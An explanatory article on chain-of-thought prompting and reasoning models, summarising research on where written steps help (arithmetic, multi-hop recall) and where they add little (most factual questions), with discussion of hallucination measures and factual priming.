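# Chain-of-thought prompting and its limits on questions that need external information

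## Step-by-step prompting and the two sources of an answer

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting gets a large language model to write intermediate steps before its answer. The user either shows the model some worked examples or adds an instruction such as "think step by step". Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) named the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* and tried it on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic puzzles. Newer systems, known as reasoning models, write long chains of steps without being asked.

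An arithmetic word problem contains all the numbers needed to solve it, but a question about the world often does little more than name a building or a person, and the other facts needed to answer it have to come from elsewhere. Whether writing out steps helps with such a question depends a good deal on where those facts are, because of how a language model produces text.

### How written steps feed later ones

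A language model handles text as tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the slightly longer text. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the tokens of the response, the probability of the whole response is a product:

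$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Each new token depends on the terms to the right of the bar, which are the prompt and everything the model has already written. Once the model has written "2 cans of 3 balls make 6 balls", the 6 is part of the input for every later token, much as if the user had typed it. Nothing in this procedure checks whether the sentence is true.

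*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes direct answers, which contain only the answer, from chains of thought, which also contain intermediate text called the reasoning trace. A small program has to extract the answer from a chain of thought. Question-answering tests usually grade only the answer, so a response with a muddled trace and a correct final answer gets full marks.

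The extra text helps because the model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. If it has to give the answer at once, all the work on a five-step problem must fit into the computation behind the first few tokens. A chain spreads the work over many tokens and keeps the intermediate results in the text, where later steps can use them. The first advantage Wei and colleagues list is that problems that need more steps can get more computation. The reasoning has to come before the answer to have this effect, because an explanation that comes afterward cannot change an answer the model has already written.

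### From worked examples to reasoning models

In the original form of the technique, the prompt begins with several solved examples, each consisting of a question, a chain of thought and an answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The chain of thought is that the cans hold 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11, so the answer is 11. The new question follows the examples, and the model continues the pattern. Wei and colleagues wrote eight such examples by hand and used them for nearly all their arithmetic tests. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change. This method is called few-shot CoT because the prompt contains a few examples.

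A zero-shot prompt contains no examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step", and used it unchanged for every kind of task. Their procedure runs the model twice. The first prompt consists of the question and that sentence, and the model responds with its reasoning. The second prompt repeats all of this, including the reasoning, and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is". This procedure explicitly feeds the written steps back into the model, while in most other uses this happens inside a single response.

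Early versions of both methods used greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable next token and so produces a single chain. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed drawing several chains at random according to the model's probabilities and returning the most frequent final answer. If five chains end in 18, 18, 26, 18 and 14, the method returns 18. The idea is that correct chains tend to reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while mistaken chains tend to reach different answers. Counting votes requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, and the paper restricts the method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers.

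A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It is far more lenient than a vote. If a model answers correctly about once in five tries, the correct answer will usually lose the vote, but the model still has a fair chance of success on pass@5.

Reasoning models learn to work step by step during training. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to produce a long chain of thought before responding. Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, suggested thinking of such models as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick. OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought from users and showed them a model-generated summary instead. The company has since deprecated o1 but kept the approach, and it described GPT-4.5, from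 February 2025, as its last model without a built-in chain of thought.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one such training procedure in detail. For its first model, R1-Zero, the company sampled 16 responses to each question and used fixed rules to check each final answer. A response earned reward for a correct answer and for keeping its reasoning between the prescribed tags. The training algorithm then scored each response by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Ignoring the format reward, if 4 of the 16 answers are right, the right ones score about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. The reasoning chains grew longer as training went on, though the reward did not depend on length.

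Two features of this recipe matter for factual questions. The reward depends on the final answer, so a chain that reaches a correct result through a false step gets the same reward as a sound one. The questions came from mathematics, coding and logic, where the prompt usually supplies most of the details needed. The recipe could still help in other areas despite these features, but they don't give the model facts it lacked.

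Reasoning models gave developers an alternative to training a bigger model. Developers can let an existing model reason for longer or draw more samples from it. Researchers call this test-time scaling.

### Facts and inference

Answering a question requires facts and inference from those facts to the answer. The model has to do the inference, but the facts can come from its weights, from the prompt, or from retrieval, which means fetching text from a search engine, database or document collection and placing it in the model's input. Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone.

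The question "Was the architect of the Sydney Opera House alive when it opened?" contains neither the architect's name nor any date. A model without other help has to recall that Jørn Utzon designed the building, that he lived from 1918 to 2008, and that the Opera House opened in 1973. It then only has to compare two dates, and since 1973 comes before 2008, the answer is yes. This is a multi-hop question, meaning that answering it requires combining two or more separate facts. A single-hop question, such as "Who designed the Sydney Opera House?", requires only one.

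Writing out the steps plausibly helps here in two ways. Once the name "Jørn Utzon" is written, it gives the model a more specific cue for the year of death than "the architect" did. The model can also compare the two years easily when both are in the text.

Errors of recall and errors of inference can also occur separately. If the model misremembers the year of Utzon's death as 1968, it can compare the dates correctly and still give the wrong answer. It might instead recall, correctly, that Utzon never saw the completed building, but wrongly infer that he died before it was finished, when in fact he had resigned from the project. More careful reasoning might well correct the faulty inference, but it is much less likely to correct the false date unless that date conflicts with another fact the model has stored. If the user pastes a short biography of Utzon and the opening date into the prompt,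 the model no longer has to recall the dates and only has to compare them.

A second question about the same building might be "Is its restaurant open tonight?" The reasoning is, if anything, easier, since it only involves checking the day against the restaurant's current hours. A chain of thought can lay out this plan, but it cannot supply the day or the hours, because they do not follow from the question or from general knowledge about restaurants.

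The opening hours may have been in the model's training data. The restaurant is called Bennelong, and the Sydney Opera House's *Bennelong* page lists dinner seven days a week. Bennelong's *Reservations* page also lists dinner every day, with bookings from 5.30pm to 8.45pm Sunday to Thursday and until 9.15pm on Friday and Saturday. But another version of the hours from Bennelong lists dinner only from Monday to Saturday, with a long jazz lunch on Sunday, so the two versions conflict on Sunday evenings. A model that had stored either version could reproduce it accurately, but that would not establish which one applies tonight.

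The model could also answer "yes". This would be a reasonable guess because most restaurants are open on most evenings, and it might be marked correct on a test with one such question, but it would still be a guess based on restaurants in general.

The day and the hours are external information, meaning that they are in neither the weights nor the prompt. A search tool can fetch them, and the text it finds becomes part of the model's input. Retrieval does not remove the need for inference, because the model still has to work out that Sunday falls within "Sunday to Thursday".

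Whether information is external depends on the model and the prompt as well as on the question. If the user writes "it's Tuesday, and here are tonight's hours", the restaurant question needs no search. A small model that never stored Utzon's dates needs outside information to answer the first question, just as every model does for the second unless the prompt supplies it.

### Counting wrong answers and refusals

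Researchers measure the knowledge stored in a model with closed-book tests, in which the model answers without retrieval or other tools. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tests reasoning models this way, as does *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) with 6,000 items from fields such as law, health and engineering.

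A model that lacks the fact can then either hallucinate, presenting a false or unsupported statement as fact, or abstain, declining to answer by saying, for example, "I don't know". *KGHaluBench* (2026) classifies responses as aligned with the reference, hallucinated or abstained. Jackson and colleagues tell the model beforehand that abstaining is better than getting the answer wrong, and Zhao and colleagues give most of their models a similar instruction.

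One question in AA-Omniscience asks for the heating value of coal coke, and the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A response of 28.0 is incorrect. A response of 25 is partially correct because it is accurate but not to the requested decimal place. A response that expresses uncertainty and gives no figure counts as not attempted.

The larger trouble is that studies divide by different things. Imagine a model that faces ten closed-book questions, gets 5 right and 3 wrong, and declines 2. Zhao and colleagues report a hallucination ratio, the wrong answers as a share of all questions, which here is 3 out of 10, or 30%. Jackson and colleagues report what they call the hallucination rate; "Omniscience hallucination rate" is a safer name for it. It is the wrong answers as a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

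$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{partially correct}+\text{incorrect}+\text{abstained}}=\frac{3}{0+3+2}=60\%$$

The ratio measures how often a user's question will get a false answer. The Omniscience rate describes the model's behavior only on questions it fails to answer correctly.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses a stranger definition, counting a hallucination whenever a model answers but should have abstained. In one of its tests, the model receives no evidence and should therefore always abstain, so even a true answer counts as a hallucination. Under that rule, the ten imaginary questions would give a hallucination rate of 80%.

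The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Give the same ten questions to a second model, which gets 8 right and 2 wrong and never declines:

| Measure | First model: 5 right, 3 wrong, 2 declined | Second model: 8 right, 2 wrong, 0 declined |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination ratio (wrong ÷ all questions) | 30% | 20% |
| Omniscience hallucination rate (wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly) | 60% | 100% |
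| Answering without evidence (answered ÷ all questions) | 80% | 100% |

The second model answers more questions correctly and gives fewer wrong answers. It also guesses whenever it lacks the answer, which is the behavior the Omniscience rate is designed to measure.

So hallucination figures from different studies cannot be compared directly. If a study also reports accuracy, dividing its hallucination ratio by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the Omniscience rate, in this case 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. This puts two studies on the same scale, but their questions may still differ in difficulty, and their prompts may differ in how strongly they encourage a model to abstain.

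## What written steps add on question answering

Researchers measure what chain-of-thought prompting adds by giving a model the same questions twice, once asking for written steps and once for the answer alone. The gain is the accuracy with steps minus the accuracy without them, in percentage points. The gain is often large on arithmetic and close to zero on most questions about the world, though questions that combine several facts are a partial exception.

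### The 2022 results

The scores that Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 are now outdated, but the pattern in them has lasted. Their largest model, Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters (weights), solved 18% of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K when the examples in the prompt showed only answers and 57% when they showed chains of thought. On problems that took a single step, the gain was tiny or negative.

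Two of the tests were closer to ordinary question answering. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions, such as where someone would go to be around people, and chains of thought made almost no difference there. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that don't state which facts the answer depends on. Answering "Would a pear sink in water?" requires knowing that density matters, recalling that a pear's density is about 0.6 g/cm³, and comparing this with the density of water. PaLM scored 75.6% on StrategyQA with chains of thought, against 69.4% for the best earlier system. The earlier system was a different model, so the gap between the scores doesn't isolate the effect of chains of thought.

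Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more improved with chain-of-thought prompting. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly.

Wei and colleagues also tested which part of the method helped on GSM8K. In one variant, the model wrote a dot for each character in the equation it needed, then gave its answer. The dots gave it extra tokens to compute with but no intermediate results to use, and it did about as well as with no steps, so the extra computation alone was not enough. Writing the steps after the answer didn't help either, and writing only the equation helped little.

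In "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", steps written after the answer did not improve accuracy, which the paper treats as a sign that chains of thought do more than activate stored knowledge. That is a fair conclusion for GSM8K, where the problems supply nearly all the facts, but the result is much weaker evidence about questions where recall is the hard part.

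### Mathematics, logic and the equals sign

Two years later, Sprague and colleagues checked how far these gains extended. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chains of thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in all. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as tracking a coin through a series of flips, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.8% with chains of thought and 56.1% without. Sprague and colleagues do not count this difference as a success, because a chain of thought uses more computation and a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount.

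"To CoT or not to CoT?" also tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and the results were much the same as in its review of earlier studies. Chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of harder problems. On commonsense, language understanding and reading comprehension, it scored about the same as answering directly. Including worked examples in the prompt did little to change which tasks benefited.

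Across the 13 datasets that test knowledge, commonsense or looser kinds of reasoning, only 59 of the 182 pairings of a model with a dataset showed a statistically significant gain under a strict threshold. Of those, 26 came from MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. To test whether written steps helped with academic knowledge or just with the mathematics and physics in these exams, Sprague and colleagues separated out the cases where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Those cases accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU. Without an equals sign, accuracy was almost identical with and without a chain of thought.

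An equals sign is a crude marker because it reflects both the type of question and whether the model calculated in its response. Still, the split is so lopsided that a better marker would be unlikely to reveal a large gain on the factual questions.

Another of their experiments helps explain the pattern. They divided solving a math or logic problem into planning, where the model turns the problem into a formal specification such as a short Python program, and execution, where the model or a Python interpreter works through that specification to get the answer. Chain of thought mainly helped with execution. When a model wrote the plan and then had to state the result immediately, it lost most of the benefit of chain of thought. Working through the plan in writing restored much of that benefit, and handing the plan to a Python interpreter usually did better still.

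Execution is often trivial for a factual question. For the question about the architect of the Sydney Opera House, execution only means comparing two years, so a wrong answer more likely comes from a misremembered fact.

### Questions that need two facts

StrategyQA was one of the few non-mathematical datasets with a consistent gain in these runs, with 10 of the 14 models improving significantly. This is less surprising given that the dataset was designed to reward methods that break a question into steps.

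Writing out steps might help with multi-hop questions where it doesn't help with other factual questions, because a name the model has written is a better cue for the next fact than one it has only computed internally. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" immediately, the model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono while computing the first word of the answer. If it can write Lennon's name first, only a single-hop question remains. A single-hop question has no such intermediate result to write down, although reasoning can help a model recall single facts in other ways.

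Chain-of-thought does not always help on multi-hop questions, however. Sprague and colleagues found no overall improvement on MuSiQue, another multi-hop dataset. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports a median gain of only 0.7 points on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The prompts in that study included the passages, so the models could read the facts instead of recalling them, which may be why writing the steps added so little.

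Ofir Press and colleagues (2022) gave the difficulty of combining known facts a name, the compositionality gap. It is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong among those whose two parts it can answer separately:

$$\text{compositionality gap}=\frac{\text{both parts right, whole question wrong}}{\text{both parts right}}$$

Press and colleagues found that even when OpenAI's GPT-3 models could answer both parts of a question separately, they missed the combined question roughly 40% of the time. This gap did not shrink as the models got bigger. Larger models recalled more single facts, but they were no better at combining the ones they had. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed that the gap persists in newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, on tasks such as finding the birth year of a book's author.

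*Composition Collapse* (2026) points out a weakness in this measure, which is that a model can get a part right once without being able to repeat it reliably. Suppose a model recalls each fact correctly 80% of the time, independently. Even if it always combines facts correctly, it will recall both in only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of two-hop questions. A researcher who had seen it answer both parts correctly beforehand would measure a gap of 36% and blame it on composition. *Composition Collapse* therefore checks that a model gives the same answer across several phrasings of each part before testing the combination. Some of the original 40% may well have been due to unstable recall.

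Press and colleagues also proposed a remedy called self-ask, a more structured kind of chain of thought. The prompt contains a few worked examples in a fixed format, and the new question follows. For the *Imagine* question, the procedure goes like this:

1. The model states that follow-up questions are needed.
2. After the label "Follow up", it writes a simpler question: who performed *Imagine*?
3. After the label "Intermediate answer", it writes that John Lennon did.
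4. It uses that name in another follow-up, asking who John Lennon's spouse was, and answers Yoko Ono.
5. With no more follow-ups to ask, it writes the final answer.

The main difference from an ordinary chain of thought is that the model has to state each subquestion before answering it. The fixed labels also make it easy for a program to stop the model after a follow-up question and get the answer from an outside source, such as a search engine. Without an outside source, every intermediate answer still comes from the model's weights.

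*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) uses a related method in which the researchers supply the subquestions, so the model does no planning. The model answers the subquestion about the linking person or thing, and a program inserts that answer into the next subquestion. The model then receives both subquestions with their answers in a final prompt and gives the overall answer. The motivation was again failure at composition, since models had answered both parts correctly but the whole question incorrectly in up to 18% of cases.

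### Combining facts without writing them down

Models answer some two-hop questions correctly without writing out any steps. A model may have combined two facts to do this, or its training text may have mentioned, for example, Yoko Ono and *Imagine* in the same sentence. Researchers studying latent reasoning, in which the intermediate step stays inside the network, have to rule out such shortcuts.

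Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used invented facts. They fine-tuned several models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The statements covered 693 sets of a person, a spouse and a city. For 450 of these sets, the training also included the two-hop question so that the models could learn the task. The test used the remaining 243, for which the models had seen only the separate facts.

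The models learned the separate facts and could usually give the city where Russ's spouse was born if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. This result alone would have justified the title of an earlier version of the paper, *The Two-Hop Curse*.

One possible explanation is that the facts are stored in the wrong order. These models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers from bottom to top. If the fact about Russ is in a high layer and the fact about Hay is in a low one, the model gets from Russ to Hay too late to use the fact about Hay. But if facts were scattered across the layers at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy should be around 50%. The models also still failed when Balesni and colleagues forced the facts into the right order by training different layers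 on each.

Llama 3 8B did much better in other conditions. It could sometimes combine two invented facts without written steps when they appeared in the same training document or together in the prompt. It could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes connect that person to facts about Scala it had already learned. It answered about 20% of these two-hop questions, a better result than it seems because it could recall the real fact only about 65% of the time. Balesni and colleagues call this success surprising and cannot fully explain it.

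They guess that the failures happen because a model stores "Hay" differently as an answer and as the subject of a question. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches it to produce the name, and training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to the name. Nothing makes the internal signal for producing "Hay" also work for looking up Hay. Writing the name out removes the problem, because the model then reads it like any other word.

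Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar result in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on made-up symbols. The training data included every individual fact, but only some of those facts also appeared in two-hop examples. The model could answer new two-hop questions if the fact needed for the final step had appeared in such examples, but failed if that fact had appeared only in isolation, however long training continued.

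The model had usually worked out the intermediate entity by the fifth layer, so the first hop was fine. The second hop was the problem. When the model learned isolated facts, its lower layers did the whole lookup and its upper layers only converted the result into an output, so the upper layers never learned to look up those facts. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by making the top four layers share parameters with the bottom four and feeding the network's output through it a second time. The layers that had learned the lookup could then do it for both hops, and the model did much better on the kinds of two-hop question it had failed before. A written step plausibly helps an ordinary model in the same way, since each new token passes through the network from the bottom layer.

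More training doesn't quickly solve the problem. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tests models on questions like "What is the birthday of X's friend?" over a population of 100,000 invented people. For people reserved for testing, models reached up to 97% accuracy on single facts, but they rarely gave the friend's birthday even after correctly answering who the friend was and when that friend was born. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) uses a task that requires no stored facts. The prompt lists three people's birth years and matches each person with someone else born in the same year. The model must then give the birth year of one of those other people. No 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens reliably beat the one-third accuracy of guessing among the three years.

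How well models combine facts without writing out the steps also depends heavily on the kind of fact. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, used real facts but removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Without written steps, the best models combined the facts in 80% of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year, as in a question about which country hosted the Olympics in the year an actress was born. The models did far better when they wrote out the steps.

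Most of these figures come from small or older models, so they shouldn't be treated as fixed limits. The largest recent models are much better at answering without written steps. Gemini 3 Pro can answer around half of two-hop questions about real facts this way, and GPT-6 Astra can answer some questions that chain four or five facts. Some recent models also benefit from meaningless filler text, unlike the models that Wei and colleagues tested with dots. Success still becomes less likely as the chain grows or the facts get more obscure, so written steps remain the safer choice for questions that need many facts.

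### Asking a model that already reasons

Most of these comparisons assume that a model reasons in writing only when asked, which was often false by 2025. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested chain-of-thought prompting on both ordinary models and reasoning models, using the 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions in GPQA Diamond. According to *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), 86 of these are in physics, 93 in chemistry and only 19 in biology, and human experts score 81.3%. Because most of the questions are in physics and chemistry, the test involves plenty of calculation and isn't a good guide to factual recall.

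Meincke and colleagues asked each question 25 times under each prompt. Among the non-reasoning models, all now superseded, "Think step by step" raised average accuracy over a direct answer by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 4.4-point gain for GPT-4o-mini was not statistically significant.

The results changed under a stricter standard, which counted a question as correct only if the model answered it correctly all 25 times. Written steps still raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 10.1 points, but they lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 17.2. The steps helped with some hard questions but introduced occasional mistakes on easy ones. One mistake in 25 attempts barely changes an average, but under this standard it makes the whole question count as wrong.

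The instruction did very little for reasoning models. It added 2.9 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 3.3, while responses took 20% to 80% longer. The models had learned to reason before responding and could do so under either prompt, so the comparison measured only the effect of the extra instruction, not the value of reasoning itself.

Ariel and colleagues showed in November 2026 that the same problem affects models whose reasoning mode is off. In 16 of the 20 published comparisons they examined, nothing had stopped the model from reasoning in an answer that was meant to be direct. When they told 29 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) to give only the final answer and never show any working, the models still wrote long answers a third of the time. To get a direct answer, the researchers wrote the beginning themselves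 and let the model add at most 16 tokens.

The measured benefit of step-by-step prompting depended on how short answers were obtained, even for the model that scored highest on mathematics in their study, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, "Let's think step by step" raised its score by 2.7 points over answers it was only asked to keep short, and by 16.0 points over answers it was forced to keep short. When only asked, it still wrote a long answer 79% of the time. If those long answers did as well as a full chain of thought, only the other 21% could improve, and the expected gain would be 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

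This casts some doubt on older rankings of which models benefit most from chain-of-thought prompting, since a model that reasons without being asked will appear to gain little. The doubt applies less to Sprague and colleagues, who checked that their direct-answer prompts produced the answer early in the response. The problem will probably get worse, because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, so telling them to "think step by step" largely asks for what they already do.

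## How reasoning helps a model recall what it has stored

Reasoning can help a model recall a single stored fact, even though it brings only small gains on most factual questions. In several experiments from 2026, models recalled noticeably more single facts when they reasoned first, although a question like "Who wrote this book?" has no steps to work through. Some of the gain remained even when the reasoning had no content.

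### Switching reasoning on and off

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested three models whose reasoning a user can switch on or off: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Each model has the same weights in both modes, so a difference in recall between modes can't come from a difference in what the model has stored. All the tests were closed-book. Half of the 2,000 questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions with checked answers. The other half came from EntityQuestions and used four templates, asking for the author of a work, a person's spouse, the maker of a product or a musician's record label.

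The researchers drew 100 answers to each question in each mode and computed pass@k for k up to 100. Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions. The gap often widened as k grew, and in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the score.

The widening matters because it separates two things that reasoning might be doing. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

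$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose reasoning raises $p$ from 2% to 20%. Pass@1 then rises by 18 points, but pass@100 only rises from 87% to nearly 100%, because the model would usually find the answer in 100 tries even without reasoning. If reasoning instead raises $p$ from 0.01% to 2%, pass@1 rises by only 2 points, but pass@100 rises from 1% to 87%. A gap that persists or widens at large k suggests that the second situation is common, and Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings up answers that are effectively unreachable without it. The qualifier "effectively" is needed because 100 failed samples can't show that the probability was zero.

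They also summarized each pair of curves in one number, the relative gain from reasoning averaged over all k, with larger k counting for more. If $a_k$ is the pass@k score with reasoning and $b_k$ is the score without it, the number is

$$\Omega=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k\left(\dfrac{a_k}{b_k}-1\right)}{\sum_{k=1}^{100}k}$$

By this measure, weaker models benefited more. Some of that may come from the formula, since a rise from 10% to 20% counts as a 100% gain, while a rise from 50% to 60% counts as only a 20% gain.

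The benefit of reasoning probably does not come entirely from multi-hop questions. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA-Verified are single-hop, and those labeled as multi-step or requiring reasoning did not benefit more than the rest, though there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

### Extra tokens without content

The tokens of a reasoning trace might help regardless of their content. Wei and colleagues tried dots in 2022, which did not help, but Gekhman and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced the reasoning trace with "Let me think.", repeated to match the trace's length, and had the model answer again.

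On SimpleQA-Verified, the model's pass@1 was 0.206 without reasoning and 0.262 with the meaningless filler text. On EntityQuestions, the filler raised pass@1 from 0.457 to 0.554. Real reasoning scored about 0.28 and 0.57 on nearly the same questions, so filler alone produced most of the gain from reasoning when the model had only one try. The researchers call this effect a computational buffer, meaning that the model uses the extra tokens for more internal computation before it answers.

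The model might also do better in reasoning mode because its training included more examples in that mode. To check this, the researchers left reasoning switched on but included "Let me think." only once. The model did worse than when the phrase was repeated, so at least part of the benefit came from the length of the text.

In one example, the question was what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 2019 without reasoning, but gave the correct year, 2018, when it reasoned first. The reasoning trace contained only a restatement of the question and a plan for a search the model could not run. Replacing the trace with filler of the same length also produced 2018, but replacing it with a single "Let me think." did not.

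On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler raised scores until the input reached about 2,048 tokens, then scores fell steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. No length of filler fully matched real reasoning, so the content of the trace must also help.

### Related facts as cues

Reasoning traces for single-hop questions tend to list candidate answers, mention related facts or describe a search, and they rarely contain a derivation. Gekhman and colleagues suspected that the related facts were what helped the model recall the answer, much as thinking about a school might help a person remember a teacher's name. They call this factual priming.

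To test this, they used another model to extract a short list of facts from each trace. They removed anything that only repeated the question, and anything that linked the question to the correct answer or to the answer the model had given. Then they switched reasoning off, put the remaining facts in the prompt, and asked the question again. For comparison, they repeated this with filler of the same length in place of the facts.

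The facts did considerably better than the filler on both sets of questions and recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. When the researchers instead put the list of facts where the reasoning trace would normally go, the EntityQuestions score matched that of full reasoning with far less text.

The list may have helped because it could still contain the answer. The filter allowed the answer to appear as long as no statement connected it to the question, because a model may mention a name in passing while searching its memory. In a stricter version, the researchers removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The list then helped less, but still clearly more than the filler.

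The question "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" shows how this can work:

1. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla", which is wrong.
2. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order, from the first to the tenth, and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev.
3. The researchers extracted the list and deleted the statement that Birendra was the tenth king.
4. With reasoning off and the other facts in the prompt, the model again answered Birendra.
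5. With filler of the same length in the prompt, it answered Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, who was the seventh king.

The filler in the last step rules out extra computation as the explanation for this case. But the case is an imperfect example of a single-hop question, because finding the tenth item in a sequence partly involves counting. Listing nine kings also turns the question into "Who came after Mahendra?", which is much closer to the wording of a history book. The experiments on EntityQuestions are better evidence for priming, because asking for a book's author involves no counting.

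Priming depends on facts the model has produced itself, and some of them may be false, which makes a wrong final answer more likely.

### Stored facts that a model cannot produce

These results imply that models store facts they often fail to produce. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many. They call a fact the model never stored an empty shelf, and one it stored but can't retrieve a lost key. Both count as wrong answers in an ordinary test score.

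They built a benchmark called WikiProfile from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles. One of them is that three former members of the band Friends Again formed the band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Each fact comes with ten questions, four of them multiple-choice, and the researchers collected eight responses to every question from 13 models, both with and without thinking. "Thinking" here covers the built-in reasoning of reasoning models and, for the GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 models, chain-of-thought prompting. If $c$ responses to a question are correct and $i$ are incorrect, the grade for that question is

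$$g=\frac{c}{c+i}$$

A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce that fact in roughly its original setting. When the fact is a bassist's name, one task gives the model the Wikipedia text up to the word "bassist" and has it continue. A second task gives the same passage followed by a question about the bassist's name. The fact counts as encoded if the grade is above 0.5 on either task. The researchers never let the model think during these tasks, because it might then work out the fact from other things it has stored.

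Recall is harder, because the surrounding passage is gone. Two differently worded questions ask who the bassist was, and two ask which band Paterson formed with the former members of Friends Again. A model knows the fact only if its grade is above 0.5 on all four. Together, the two definitions sort facts into five profiles:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
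| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The strongest models in the study, from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, however, they failed to recall many of the facts they had encoded. These made up 25.8% of all the facts for Gemini 3 Pro and 33.7% for GPT-5. With thinking, both models recalled more than half of these facts, and the share ranged from 40% to 65% across the reasoning models.

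Making a model bigger mainly helped with storage. Encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest Gemma 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 23% in the largest (27 billion). But the share of facts that the model had encoded but could not directly recall rose to 40% in the largest model.

The figures for recall failure depend on a demanding definition of knowing. A model that always names a band's bassist correctly but can't name the band from the bassist does not count as knowing the fact. The larger models failed only on such reverse questions for 40% to 50% of the facts counted as unknown. A user who asks about facts only in the order Wikipedia presents them would therefore run into fewer failures than the table shows.

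Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations for the benefit of thinking. Thinking might make answers more varied, so that one of the eight is more likely to be correct by luck. It might let the model infer a fact from others, for example by using what it knows about clubs in Manchester to guess where Oasis first played. Or it might help the model recall the stored fact directly.

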